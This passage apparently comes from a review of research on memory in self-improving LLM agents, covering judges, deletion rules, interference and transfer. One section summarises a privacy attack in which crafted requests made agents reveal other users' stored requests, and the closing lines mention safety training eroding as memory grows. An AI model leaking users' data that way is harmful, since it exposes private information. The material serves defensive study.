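In another test, they added random noise to the driving agent's starting records. Performance dropped quickly, within 500 tasks, even when the agent stored nothing new. Copying flawed records can therefore greatly reduce performance even if the errors never spread to new records.

A toy model gives a sense of how far errors can spread. Suppose the agent from the opening example retrieves one record per task, and fails 40% of tasks when that record is right and 80% when it is wrong. If a share *w* of the records is wrong, the agent fails a share 0.4 + 0.4*w* of its tasks. Some of those failures get past the judge, which changes *w*. Repeating the calculation until *w* settles gives these results:

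| What the judge accepts | Wrong records at first | Wrong records in the long run | Accuracy in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% of right attempts, 30% of wrong ones | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% of right attempts, 10% of wrong ones | 7% | 8% | 57% |

Errors level off in this model because the agent sometimes succeeds despite a wrong record. Accuracy still eventually falls from 60% to 50% with the lenient judge, and to 57% with the stricter one. The model leaves out the benefit of having more records to choose from, which can outweigh the harm from wrong ones.

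### Storing everything or only what passes a check

Xiong and colleagues compared four storage policies. A fixed memory holds only the starting records. Another policy stores every attempt. The other two use a judge. The coarse judge is a model that does not have the correct answer, and for EHRAgent it is simply the agent's own signal that it considers the task complete. The strict judge compares the result with the correct answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the final number of records in parentheses:

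| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Store everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Coarse judge | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Strict judge | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

Storing everything gave the lowest score for all three agents, though for CIC-IoT Agent the difference from a fixed memory was negligible. Filtering records with the strict judge gave the highest score for all three, and EHRAgent kept less than half as many records as it did when storing everything.

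The coarse judge also let many wrong records through. With this judge, EHRAgent attempted 2,392 tasks and solved about 750, but it added 1,781 records, so at least 1,031 of them (58%) must have been wrong. It still solved nearly twice as many tasks as it did with its 100 starting records. AgentDriver did worse with the coarse judge than with a fixed memory, although as few as 24% of its added records may have been failures. The share of wrong records therefore doesn't determine how much harm they do. EHRAgent may have been harmed less because it reads four records at a time and can compare them, while AgentDriver reads only one. Wrong programs may also have shown EHRAgent how to query the database.

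With the strict judge, AgentDriver at first did worse than the version with corrected records, but it gradually caught up and slightly overtook it after about 2,000 tasks. The strict judge was nearly perfect, and an agent in ordinary use would need a person or a reliable test to check its work that accurately.

### Correct records that mislead

A record can pass a strict check and still be a bad example. Suppose a program finds a patient's latest blood test by taking the last row of a table. It gives the right answer if the rows are in date order, but an agent that copies it for a table sorted differently may report an old result. In the conference version of their study, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe such records as "seemingly correct executions" with limited or misleading value. Sarukkai and colleagues likewise found that some successful trajectories led to later failures.

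An agent can look for these records by tracking what happens when it uses them. Under history-based deletion, it removes a record if

*n* ≥ 5 and (Φ₁ + … + Φₙ) ÷ *n* ≤ β

where *n* is the number of times it has retrieved the record, Φ is the judge's score for each task in which it did so, and β is a threshold. For EHRAgent with the strict judge, β was 0.7. If the agent retrieved a record for ten tasks and solved six of them, the average would be 0.6 and the record would go. Xiong and colleagues point out that evaluations of later tasks thus provide free labels for the quality of earlier records. They are free only if something already evaluates those tasks.

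A simpler rule deletes records that the agent has hardly used lately. For EHRAgent, that meant any record it had not retrieved in the last 200 tasks. A third option combines the two. The paper's formula for it would delete only records that meet both conditions, but the combined memories were smaller than those under either rule alone, so meeting one condition was apparently enough. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

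| Judge | What the agent deletes | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Nothing | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict | Little-used records | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Strict | Records with poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Strict | Both | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |
| Coarse | Nothing | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Coarse | Little-used records | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Coarse | Records with poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
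| Coarse | Both | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |

Deleting little-used records shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, so most stored records contributed very little. With the strict judge, deleting records with poor results raised two of the three scores by about four points, but with the coarse judge it lowered CIC-IoT Agent's score by 7.6 points, to well below the score with a fixed memory. The coarse judge mistakenly admits some bad records, and its mistakes in scoring later tasks can lead the agent to delete good ones.

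The researchers report that selective storage and deletion gain an average of 10 points over storing everything. That is roughly the average over both judges when the agent uses both deletion rules. The gain is about 17 points with the strict judge and between four and five with the coarse judge, so most of the benefit depends on having a reliable judge.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that history-based deletion works because it removes records the agent can't reuse. The deleted records' inputs were about as similar to the new tasks as the remaining records' inputs were, but the agent's outputs were much less similar to the deleted records' outputs. That fits their explanation, although an agent that rightly ignored bad records would produce the same pattern. The average used to choose which records to delete also depends on how hard the tasks were, as do the scores Sarukkai and colleagues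 gave their records.

With selective deletion and a limit of 100 records, EHRAgent still did better than with its 100 original records. When the tasks came in three distinct groups, one after another, performance with selective deletion generally stayed close to its level with the original task order.

### Errors that return in new lessons

Deleting a bad lesson may not end its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* distinguishes error propagation, in which an agent retrieves a faulty entry and acts on it, from error reproduction, in which the same error ends up in a newly written lesson. In error reproduction, a bad lesson influences an attempt, the agent stores the attempt, and a curator later draws a similar lesson from it.

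A curator might conclude from the kitchen trajectory that the agent should put an object in the fridge once before washing it. The agent follows this advice with a pear and eventually succeeds, despite the same unnecessary detour. The curator may then write the lesson again from that record, and two successes now seem to support it. Deleting the original lesson leaves the new one in place, and even if both are deleted, the curator could write it a third time from the two stored trajectories.

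The paper breaks the chance of this happening in a single update into three parts:

P(a faulty lesson returns and enters memory) = *q* × α × η

Here *q* is the chance that the curator reads records from attempts made with a faulty lesson in the prompt, α is the chance that it then writes a faulty lesson, and η is the chance that this lesson enters memory. If these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance that all three happen is 10% per update. Designers can try to lower *q* by changing which records the curator reads, α by changing how it writes lessons, and η by changing which lessons it may store.

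The paper's proposal, anti-persistence, sets η to zero by never storing lessons. The agent keeps only trajectories and outcomes. For each new task, it can write temporary guidance from similar attempts, which it discards afterward. It has four options:

- read up to five past attempts as they are
- extract patterns of action from successes
- write an overall strategy from successes
- write warnings from failures, with one success for contrast if available

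To choose among them, the software looks up the ten most similar tasks in a log of past choices and gives each option a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln 10 ÷ *n*)

The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks, and the reward is slightly lower if the option required an extra model call. Here *n* is the number of those ten tasks that used the option, so the last term favours options with little evidence so far. In the paper's invented example, an agent has to heat an egg. Writing warnings averaged a reward of 0.65 over two tasks, for a score of 1.19, while reading past attempts directly averaged 0.10 over two tasks, for a score of 0.64. The agent therefore writes warnings, such as one against using the microwave before picking up the object, and then discards them.

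The experiments used three open models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The agents learned from ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the researchers then froze their memories and tested them on other tasks. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations:

| What the memory keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
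| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Anti-persistence beat the lessons-only and trajectories-only memories in all nine combinations, and it beat the memory with both in eight. It also used the fewest model calls on average, because it sometimes skips the extra call and its attempts were shorter in some environments.

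In a closer comparison, the agent received the temporary guidance in both conditions but stored it for later tasks in only one. Storing it lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld, slightly below the 29.3% it scored without memory, and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost less, falling from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop.

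These results are good evidence against storing this kind of guidance, but they don't show that it fails because agents reproduce the errors in it. Guidance written for the current task should fit it better than guidance written for an old one, even if neither contains an error. Some failures also look quite different from a spreading mistake. With both trajectories and lessons in memory, Llama-4-Scout averaged only 1.15 model calls per ScienceWorld task, so it usually stopped almost immediately.

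The paper looks directly for reproduction. It flags a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 points, if a flagged lesson had been in the prompt for one of the attempts behind them. But lessons about hard tasks will tend to get flagged whether or not they are wrong, and so will later lessons about the same tasks. Reproduction probably happens, but nobody has measured how much of the damage it causes.

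Another experiment comes close to the test of false advice suggested earlier. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of AppWorld lessons with the same scope, one correct and one incorrect. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 40% of 30 tasks with the correct lessons, 20% with the incorrect ones and 23% with no lessons. So the content of the lessons mattered, but the model solved only about one fewer task with incorrect lessons than with none. A single round of bad advice therefore looks fairly harmless, though 30 tasks are too few to be confident.

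Checking lessons before storing them helps in some designs. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, a lesson-only memory improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop. But adding the screened lessons to the anti-persistence agent, which writes temporary guidance for each task, lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even lessons that pass a strong model's inspection can be worse than guidance written for the task. However, the anti-persistence agent must work out reliable advice again each time it needs it, and errors can still return through stored trajectories, which the temporary guidance influenced.

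### With and without correct answers

Two finance tests show how much a distilled memory depends on feedback. FiNER, the labelling test mentioned earlier, has 139 possible labels. Formula asks the model to apply financial concepts and calculate an answer. *Agentic Context Engineering* reports these scores for DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Method | Correct answers available to the curator? | FiNER | Formula |
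|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | Yes | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | No | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| ACE, online | Yes | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, online | No | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| ACE, offline | Yes | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| ACE, offline | No | 71.1% | 83.0% |

Dynamic Cheatsheet improved both scores when it had the correct answers and lowered both when it did not. ACE's results depended more on the task. Without the answers, it lost nearly all its benefit on FiNER offline and fell below the baseline online, but it kept most of its benefit on Formula. One likely reason is that a model can check Formula's calculations by repeating them, but has no similar way to detect a wrong choice among FiNER's 139 similar labels.

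*Agentic Context Engineering* concludes that both ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet can get worse without reliable feedback, because misleading signals pollute the memory. In its tests with other models, without access to correct answers, Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered GPT-OSS-120B's FiNER score from 66.6% to 55.8%, GPT-5.1's from 73.5% to 70.0% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 62.5% to 59.0%, while ACE raised them to 70.5%, 75.2% and 63.6%. So the way a system writes and updates its lessons affects how well it copes with poor feedback.

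The researchers also tested ACE by building a FiNER playbook offline with the correct answers available, but instructing the reflector to produce harmful advice at regular intervals. The score was 78.3% with no harmful updates, 77.0% with one in ten, 76.1% with one in five, and 66.7% when every update was harmful. Making a fifth of the updates harmful lowered the score by 2.2 points, while withholding the correct answers lowered it by 7.2.

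The difference may arise because sabotage is occasional, while a model without the correct answers is likely to repeat its own mistakes. If it confuses two financial labels, it will probably do so each time they come up, and each attempt will seem to confirm the last. Access to correct answers also mattered more than the strength of the reflector. With the answers available, replacing the DeepSeek-V3.1 reflector with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B lowered the score by only 1.7 points, and replacing it with GPT-5.1 raised the score by 0.2.

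This may also explain why ReasoningBank's success rate hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated less accurate judges. If the simulated mistakes were random, good records of similar tasks could often make up for them. Suzgun and colleagues' map of right and wrong answers suggests that a real judge is more likely to be wrong about a whole group of similar tasks.

### When many attempts support a faulty lesson

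A lesson can be unsafe to trust even when many attempts lead to it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at IBM. The system extracts one to three lessons from each AppWorld trajectory and merges near-duplicates into guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons merged into it.

One guideline with high support covered functions that return results one page at a time: "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". This works if the agent knows the page limit, because a page that isn't full must be the last. But the agent assumed a limit of 20, and the function's default was 5.

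Suppose a user has 12 playlists. With the default limit, the function returns them in pages of 5, 5 and 2:

| Step | What the agent should do | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Page 1 has 5 playlists | 5 equals the real limit, so continue | 5 is less than 20, so stop |
| Page 2 has 5 playlists | Continue | Never requested |
| Page 3 has 2 playlists | 2 is less than 5, so stop | Never requested |
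| Playlists found | 12 | 5 |

The number 12 is invented, but the agent did make this mistake, which caused it to fail a task that it had solved without memory. The agent could not have noticed the mistake from the result, because a short list of playlists looks like any other list.

Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand to tell the agent to set the page limit itself, so it no longer had to guess the default, and to keep requesting pages until one came back empty. The agent then solved the task again. Its score on the hardest group of tasks also rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, but this is a gain of only about four tasks, and the researchers treat differences of fewer than about five as noise.

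AppWorld's own tests decided which attempts had succeeded, so the labels were accurate and the judge didn't cause this error. The lesson left out a condition, that the agent must know the page limit, and this kind of omission can't be detected from correct labels alone. The advice works whenever the agent happens to know the limit, and each such success can add to its support.

Support from several lessons would be strong evidence for a guideline if the lessons were independent. If each had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that five were all wrong would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But the same model wrote all these lessons about the same applications. If they share one mistaken assumption, the chance that all five are wrong could be as high as 20%. In a system that keeps learning while it uses its guidelines, error reproduction could further raise the number of supporting lessons, because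 attempts that follow a guideline produce records from which a curator can derive it again.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that support measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct. Their system could not mark a guideline as contradicted, outdated or harmful, and they would not run a memory unattended without some signal of correctness or recency. Recency helps when the facts have changed, for example when a function gets a new default. It would not have helped with the page limit if the newest lesson repeated the old assumption. Finding that mistake requires testing the guideline on a task where the default differs from the agent's guess, or checking it against the records it came from, if the system has kept them.

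## How memory from one task or user affects another

A memory that is accurate for the tasks it came from can still make an agent fail at a different task. Researchers call this interference, and how it arises depends on the memory's design.

Stored trajectories usually cause mistakes when the agent retrieves one from a similar task that differs in an important detail. For example, a request to "put a clean apple in the fridge" can retrieve a record of putting an unwashed apple there, and an agent that copies it will skip the washing.

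Interference in a distilled memory usually comes from a rule that the curator wrote as general but that only holds for some tasks. After seeing only simple chores that involve moving an object, a curator might write "Take the object straight to its destination", which is wrong whenever the agent has to clean, heat or cool the object first. The curator has little reason to add a condition until it sees a task where the rule fails.

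### Measuring transfer and forgetting

Suppose an agent learns from a series of moving chores and then from a series of cleaning chores. These scores are invented:

| What the memory was built from | Moving chores solved | Cleaning chores solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chores only | 90% | – |
| Cleaning chores only | – | 60% |
| Moving chores, then cleaning chores | 84% | 50% |

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on a new kind of task. Here it is 50 − 60 = −10 points, because the agent does worse at cleaning if it learned from moving chores first. Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on an old kind of task. Here it is 84 − 90 = −6 points. Negative backward transfer is called forgetting.

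An agent can forget in this sense even if its memory still holds every record, because only a few records fit in the prompt and new ones can displace old ones that would have been more useful.

A memory can show negative forward transfer and still help the agent. If this agent solved 40% of cleaning chores with no memory, the mixed memory would add ten percentage points.

### Which transfers better, trajectories or lessons?

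In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) ran this kind of experiment in two environments. The ALFWorld tasks were moving chores and cleaning chores. In BabyAI, where an agent moves through a grid of rooms, the tasks were a mixed group (going to an object, picking one up or opening a door) and a uniform group (searching for an object). The agent ran on Qwen-Plus, learned from 200 tasks of each kind, and then tried 100 test tasks. For each task, it retrieved either one whole trajectory or the roughly three lessons a model had written from one attempt.

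These are the scores on the harder kind of task in each environment, in percent:

| Test and memory | No memory | Learned from harder tasks only | Learned from easier tasks first | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld cleaning, trajectories | 54 | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld cleaning, lessons | 54 | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |
| BabyAI search, trajectories | 49 | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 |
| BabyAI search, lessons | 49 | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |

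Hu and colleagues conclude that lessons transfer more reliably than trajectories. The BabyAI result supports this, since the agent with mixed experience scored nine points higher with lessons. In ALFWorld, though, it scored almost the same with either. When the experience included moving chores, the trajectory memory lost its large lead over the lesson memory at cleaning but did not fall behind it. Each score averages only two runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

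The ALFWorld loss came from tasks the agent could not solve without memory. Adding trajectories of moving chores lowered the memory's gain by 26.1 points but improved its regression by 4.6 points. An agent is more likely to follow a bad example on a chore it needs help with, because it depends little on what it retrieves for chores it can already do.

In one test, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge. It retrieved a record of moving a bowl, found a bowl on the dining table, and reasoned that the bowl was probably clean because the table was a clean surface. It put the bowl in the fridge without washing it and failed. In another test, it carried a towel to the sink, looked for soap, put the towel in the sink and took it out again, but never issued the command to clean it. When it had lessons to draw on, it retrieved the advice that the cleaning command works only at a cleaning station,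 and it succeeded.

Learning from the harder tasks first lowered scores less. An agent that follows a record of a cleaning task when it only needs to move an object takes an unnecessary step but still finishes. In ALFWorld, the score on moving tasks fell by only 0.5 points with stored trajectories and 2.5 points with lessons. On BabyAI's mixed tasks, earlier experience with search tasks raised the score by about seven points with both kinds of memory.

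The evidence on forgetting is weaker. After the agent went on to moving chores, its cleaning score fell by 5.5 points with trajectories and 3.5 with lessons. In BabyAI, the search score fell by 4.0 points with trajectories and rose by 3.5 with lessons.

### Storing lessons together or separately

Hu and colleagues also varied how the agent stored its lessons. It could keep all the lessons from one attempt as a bundle, indexed by the request, or store each lesson separately with a description of when to use it. In a third version, it stored them separately and searched again every four steps. These are the BabyAI results when the mixed tasks came first:

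| Storage | Search score, learned from searches only | Search score, mixed tasks first | Forward transfer | Change in mixed-task score after learning to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 | 0.0 |
| Separate | 32.0 | 47.0 | +15.0 | −10.0 |
| Separate, repeated searches | 48.0 | 45.5 | −2.5 | +3.0 |

Separate storage had the best forward transfer but also the worst forgetting. Nearly all the lessons from search tasks contained the same advice about scanning rooms and trying doors. Once these lessons filled the memory, the agent often retrieved them when it returned to the mixed tasks. Its score on those tasks fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, below the 70% it achieved without memory. The older lessons were still stored, but the agent retrieved them less often.

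The forward transfer of 15 points is less impressive because it starts from a very low score. When the agent used separate storage and had only search experience, 88.5% of requests retrieved the same lesson first, and 240 retrievals returned only 13 different lessons. Earlier lessons from the mixed tasks added some variety, but the agent scored 47.0%, below both the 49% it scored without memory and the 55.0% it scored with bundles.

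ALFWorld shows the opposite mismatch. The version with repeated searches had slightly negative forward transfer at cleaning (−1.5 points) but scored 78.0%, compared with 72.0% for bundles and 53.0% for separate storage with a single search. Someone choosing a memory should therefore compare final scores as well as transfer.

### Helpful and harmful histories

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, tested longer and more varied sequences. They first estimated which tasks help with which others, by giving a model one solved task as an example and measuring the change in its score on another:

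M(i, j) = (score on j with i as an example) − (score on j with no example)

The experiment covered every pair among 120 programming tasks and every pair among 120 tasks that involve using software tools over several turns. A pair counted as helpful or harmful if at least two of the three models tested showed that effect.

Yang and colleagues tested eight memory systems, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each test tracks the agent's score on one probe task. The agent attempts the probe with an empty memory, again after learning from five helpful tasks, and then at intervals during a stream of 100 other tasks, of which 70% are either helpful or harmful to the probe. Attempts at the probe never enter the memory, so any lasting change in the score should come from the other tasks.

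In the mostly harmful programming streams, every system ended below its score after the five helpful tasks. A system that retrieved similar trajectories without filtering fell by 14.3 points, while AutoSkill, which distils attempts into reusable skills, fell by only 0.8. Even in the mostly helpful streams, five of the eight systems declined. Scores on the tool-use tasks changed much less, by about five points at most.

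The benchmark's forgetting score needs some care, because it averages only the drops:

forgetting = average of max(0, score after the helpful tasks − later score)

If a probe's score starts at 60% and then alternates between 50% and 70%, the forgetting score is five points, although the probe's average is still 60%. Some of the reported forgetting is therefore ordinary variation.

In the long programming streams, six of the eight systems unexpectedly had higher forward transfer when the streams were mostly harmful than when they were mostly helpful, though the difference was negligible for AutoSkill. Yang and colleagues sampled the two sets of streams separately, so differences between the probe tasks may explain this result.

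A shorter experiment used the same probes for every condition, with two blocks of five tasks between attempts. A helpful block raised the probe score for all eight systems. A harmful block lowered it for four, by as much as 14.7 points, but the other four improved. When a helpful block followed a harmful one, seven of the eight recovered. The most recent experience seems to matter more than the full history, at least over such short sequences.

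### Filtering memory when the agent uses it

To address this problem, Yang and colleagues propose selective experience use, which leaves the store unchanged but adds a check between retrieval and the attempt. A model reads the new task with everything the agent has retrieved, then keeps the material as it is, replaces it with a short summary of what applies, or discards it. The summary is temporary, like the guidance in the anti-persistence design described earlier. In the clean apple example, the retrieved record has no washing step, so the model could keep only the advice on where apples tend to be.

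Adding the filter to three of the memory systems lowered the forgetting score in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 16.8 points, and improved forward transfer in 10. The comparisons covered each system on both kinds of task with both kinds of stream.

The filter could reduce forgetting without keeping the right material, since an agent that ignored its memory would have nothing to forget. Forward transfer also improved, which suggests that the filter does more than make the agent ignore its memory, but average performance rose in only eight of the 12 comparisons. AutoSkill lost 2.2 and 3.3 points on the programming streams, perhaps because the filter removed or shortened skills that were already useful. AutoSkill had been the best system on those tasks without the filter, so a filter probably helps most when retrieval is poor.

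### A control direction that reverses

A filter is less likely to reject a memory that looks current but contains one outdated value than a memory that visibly belongs to another task. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes a clear example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. Each game has several levels, and a strategy that clears one can fail on the next. The agent kept its knowledge in Python scripts and text notes, and it could also search a complete log of its actions and their results.

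In one game, the agent had to bring two markers together, and its horizontal controls were mirrored. The action that brought the markers together on level 4 had the opposite effect on level 5, and the direction reversed again on level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5. If +1 stands for the direction on level 4, one run went like this:

| Level | Correct direction | Direction carried over | What the agent did |
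|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | – | Stored +1 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | Failed, then changed the value to −1 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | Failed again, then restored +1 |

The correction on level 5 was accurate but caused the next mistake. Checking the old log could not have prevented this, because the stored direction was right for the level where the agent recorded it.

In the other two runs, the agent rewrote its script to make the direction a parameter, a value that must be supplied each time the script runs. On level 6, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The repair works because the script keeps the rule that holds for the whole game, that the controls have a direction, but can't run until the agent supplies the direction for the current level, so the agent has to work it out again.

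A written lesson can also include a check. For example, "Press left to bring the markers together" could become "At the start of each level, test which direction brings the markers together." The IBM researchers made a similar change to the guideline on paged results so that the agent no longer assumed a page limit. But an agent can overlook a written instruction, whereas a script stops if an argument is missing. In all three runs, the notes gave the direction for each level as a fact, without an instruction to check it again.

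Wu and colleagues call a fixed value carried into the wrong task the most harmful error they found. In this game, it did only modest harm. The run that repeated the mistake still cleared all 183 levels in the benchmark's public games and was the most efficient of their seven runs. A wrong value would do more harm when an agent can't undo its actions, such as sending a payment.

The agent sometimes made the wrong kind of change. In one run of another game, the agent, using the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, made the step size a parameter in its script for level 2, then hard-coded the value when it rewrote the script for level 3.

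The agent rarely reused old scripts directly. Of 630 cases in which one script called another, only 33 crossed from one level to the next, and the agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level. When it rewrote a script, it tended to keep the rules of the game and replace details such as the layout. It could discard scripts with little loss because the log still held the evidence behind them.

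### Keeping separate memories

Another way to limit interference is to divide the memory into groups, so that the agent mostly sees experience from similar tasks. In the system that *RIZZ* describes, a model gives each request a two-part label, such as "completing a code snippet" and "working with NumPy arrays", and the system uses the label to choose a group. Each group has its own successful examples, rules and common mistakes, which the system updates only after automatically checking the answer.

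The separation is only partial, because the agent can retrieve successful examples and rules from any group. Only the record of mistakes stays local. The reported tests don't isolate the effect of the family and global playbooks.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system raised the average score from 63.7% to 70.6% on TRACE, a sequence of eight kinds of language task, and from 60.1% to 63.4% on StreamBench, which mixes medical diagnosis, programming and factual questions. On τ-Bench, where an agent serves airline and retail customers, the success rate rose from 35.2% to 40.0%. The largest increase, from 20.2% to 48.4%, was on a test of recalling past conversations, which is closer to remembering facts about a user than to learning how to do tasks.

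Separation seems to explain a small part of these gains. On a sample of TRACE with GPT-4o-mini, putting everything into one group lowered the score from 50.5% to 48.5%. Removing the stored rules and examples from the prompt lowered it to 43.9%. Three runs of the full system on a similar sample differed by up to 1.5 points, so the effect of separation may be smaller than two points.

The comparison with ACE is also weak evidence about separation. ACE scored only 4.7% on TRACE, mainly because its playbook outgrew the model's context window. On the diagnosis questions, the scoring program took the first number in each reply as the answer, but that number often came from the patient's history. ACE chose the right diagnosis in about 70% of the replies that the researchers checked but received credit for only 9%.

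Splitting experience into groups also leaves each group with less to learn from. A set of 1,000 data-science programming problems spread across about forty groups, most with fewer than ten examples. The system scored 46.7% on these problems with memory grouped this way, compared with 53.6% without memory. Merging the small groups by programming library did not recover the loss, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

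*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups trajectories by procedure instead of by subject. A shopping task and a library search might share a cluster if both consist of searching, comparing results and choosing one. A model assigns each new trajectory to a cluster and writes a skill from the trajectories in it. For a new task, the agent retrieves similar trajectories from the same environment, along with the skills from their clusters. It therefore sees commands that work in its current environment and advice that may draw on other environments.

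A cluster splits when it contains more than 50 trajectories and they have become too varied. The test for variety is

R = ‖(**x**₁ + … + **x**ₙ) ÷ n‖ < 0.95

where each **x** is a trajectory's embedding, scaled to length 1. If all the embeddings point the same way, R is 1, and it falls as they spread out. For a cluster of about 50, a value of 0.95 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 between trajectories, so the threshold tolerates fairly little variety.

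The agent learned from ten environments in turn, including ALFWorld, WebShop and τ-Bench. These are the average scores at the end, in percent:

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 41.1 | 34.0 |
| Synapse | 39.2 | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| ExpeL | 41.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| AutoSkill | 33.2 | 40.6 | 35.8 |
| LifeMem | 44.1 | 48.0 | 46.5 |

LifeMem also had positive backward transfer with all three models. As the agent learned from later environments, its scores on earlier ones rose by an average of 3% to 7% of their previous value. AutoSkill's scores fell the most with each model, by 6% to 9%, although it was the most stable system in PATH-Bench's harmful programming streams. Resistance to forgetting therefore seems to depend on the tasks as much as on the memory design.

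Most of LifeMem's benefit comes from trajectories. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 42.8% with trajectories alone, 37.6% with skills alone and 44.1% with both. Skills were more useful in an unfamiliar setting. When the memory came only from retail tasks, GPT-4o-mini solved 38% of airline tasks with skills alone and 26% with Synapse's retrieved trajectories, compared with 32% without memory.

In these main tests, similar environments came one after another. When Qiu and colleagues shuffled all the tasks, LifeMem's score fell from 44.1% to 39.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 48.0% to 44.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding new trajectories in batches of five recovered 45% of the loss with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent that gets unrelated requests throughout the day may therefore benefit less from clustering, even though it has more need to keep its experiences separate.

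A less drastic option is to protect useful entries within a shared memory. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that new memories could displace old ones that the agent still needed. When the researchers protected entries with a good record and left the others open to change, the average loss on old tasks fell from 2.3% to 0.7%.

### Private details in a shared memory

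When several people use the same agent, its memory can also pass information from one user to another. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tests this with EHRAgent, the patient-records agent described earlier, and with a shopping agent. Each agent ran on GPT-4o and had 200 stored records of past requests and the agent's solutions. The researchers acted as a user who could send requests but had no direct access to the memory. They worded their requests so that the agent would reveal the past requests it had retrieved as examples.

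| Agent | Different records retrieved in 30 attempts | Past requests revealed |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 55 | 50 |
| Shopping agent | 27 | 26 |

The agents leaked almost everything they retrieved, so the number of records leaked depended mainly on how many different ones the attempts could retrieve. The search method therefore affected privacy as well as accuracy. With 200 records stored, EHRAgent revealed 50 past requests when it matched them by spelling and 20 when it used a common embedding model. Larger stores usually leaked more records in total, but a smaller share of what they held.

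Instructing the model to keep its examples secret might help, but it relies on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate. A safer design has ordinary software check who owns each record before retrieval, so that another user's data never enters the prompt. Grouping records by task doesn't provide this protection, because two patients with the same illness would fall into the same group. The RIZZ paper warns that its separate groups are not a privacy mechanism, and it recommends access controls, encryption, limits on how long data is kept, and ways for users to correct or delete their data.

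Distillation should somewhat reduce the risk of exposing private details, since a lesson such as "Check kidney function before choosing a dose" is useful without the patient's name. But there seems to be no direct test of how reliably curators remove these details, and several designs may keep them. ReasoningBank stores the original request and trajectory along with its lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet's lessons include examples, which may come from a user's question. Even a lesson without a name could identify someone if it describes a rare condition or an unusual order.

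A user's data is also harder to delete from lessons than from trajectories. If a user asks for this, the software can find and remove their trajectories. But a lesson may combine evidence from many users, so removing one person's contribution may require rebuilding the lesson, which is possible only if the system has recorded where it came from.

Information can also carry over from one purpose to another when only one person uses the agent. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, warns that details a user gives in one conversation may resurface in an unrelated one. Many of these agents have memory turned on by default and don't make clear how long they keep information. The researchers found that what agents stored differed from what users could see, and they demonstrated a leak to a third party from Gemini when it had access to tools and memory. If several agents share a memory,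 one compromised agent could expose information from all of them.

### Habits learned on harmless tasks

Interference can affect an agent's caution as well as its competence. Shao, Ren and colleagues reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) that an agent's safety training can become less effective as its memory grows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues then tested in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) whether this happens when every stored experience comes from a harmless task.

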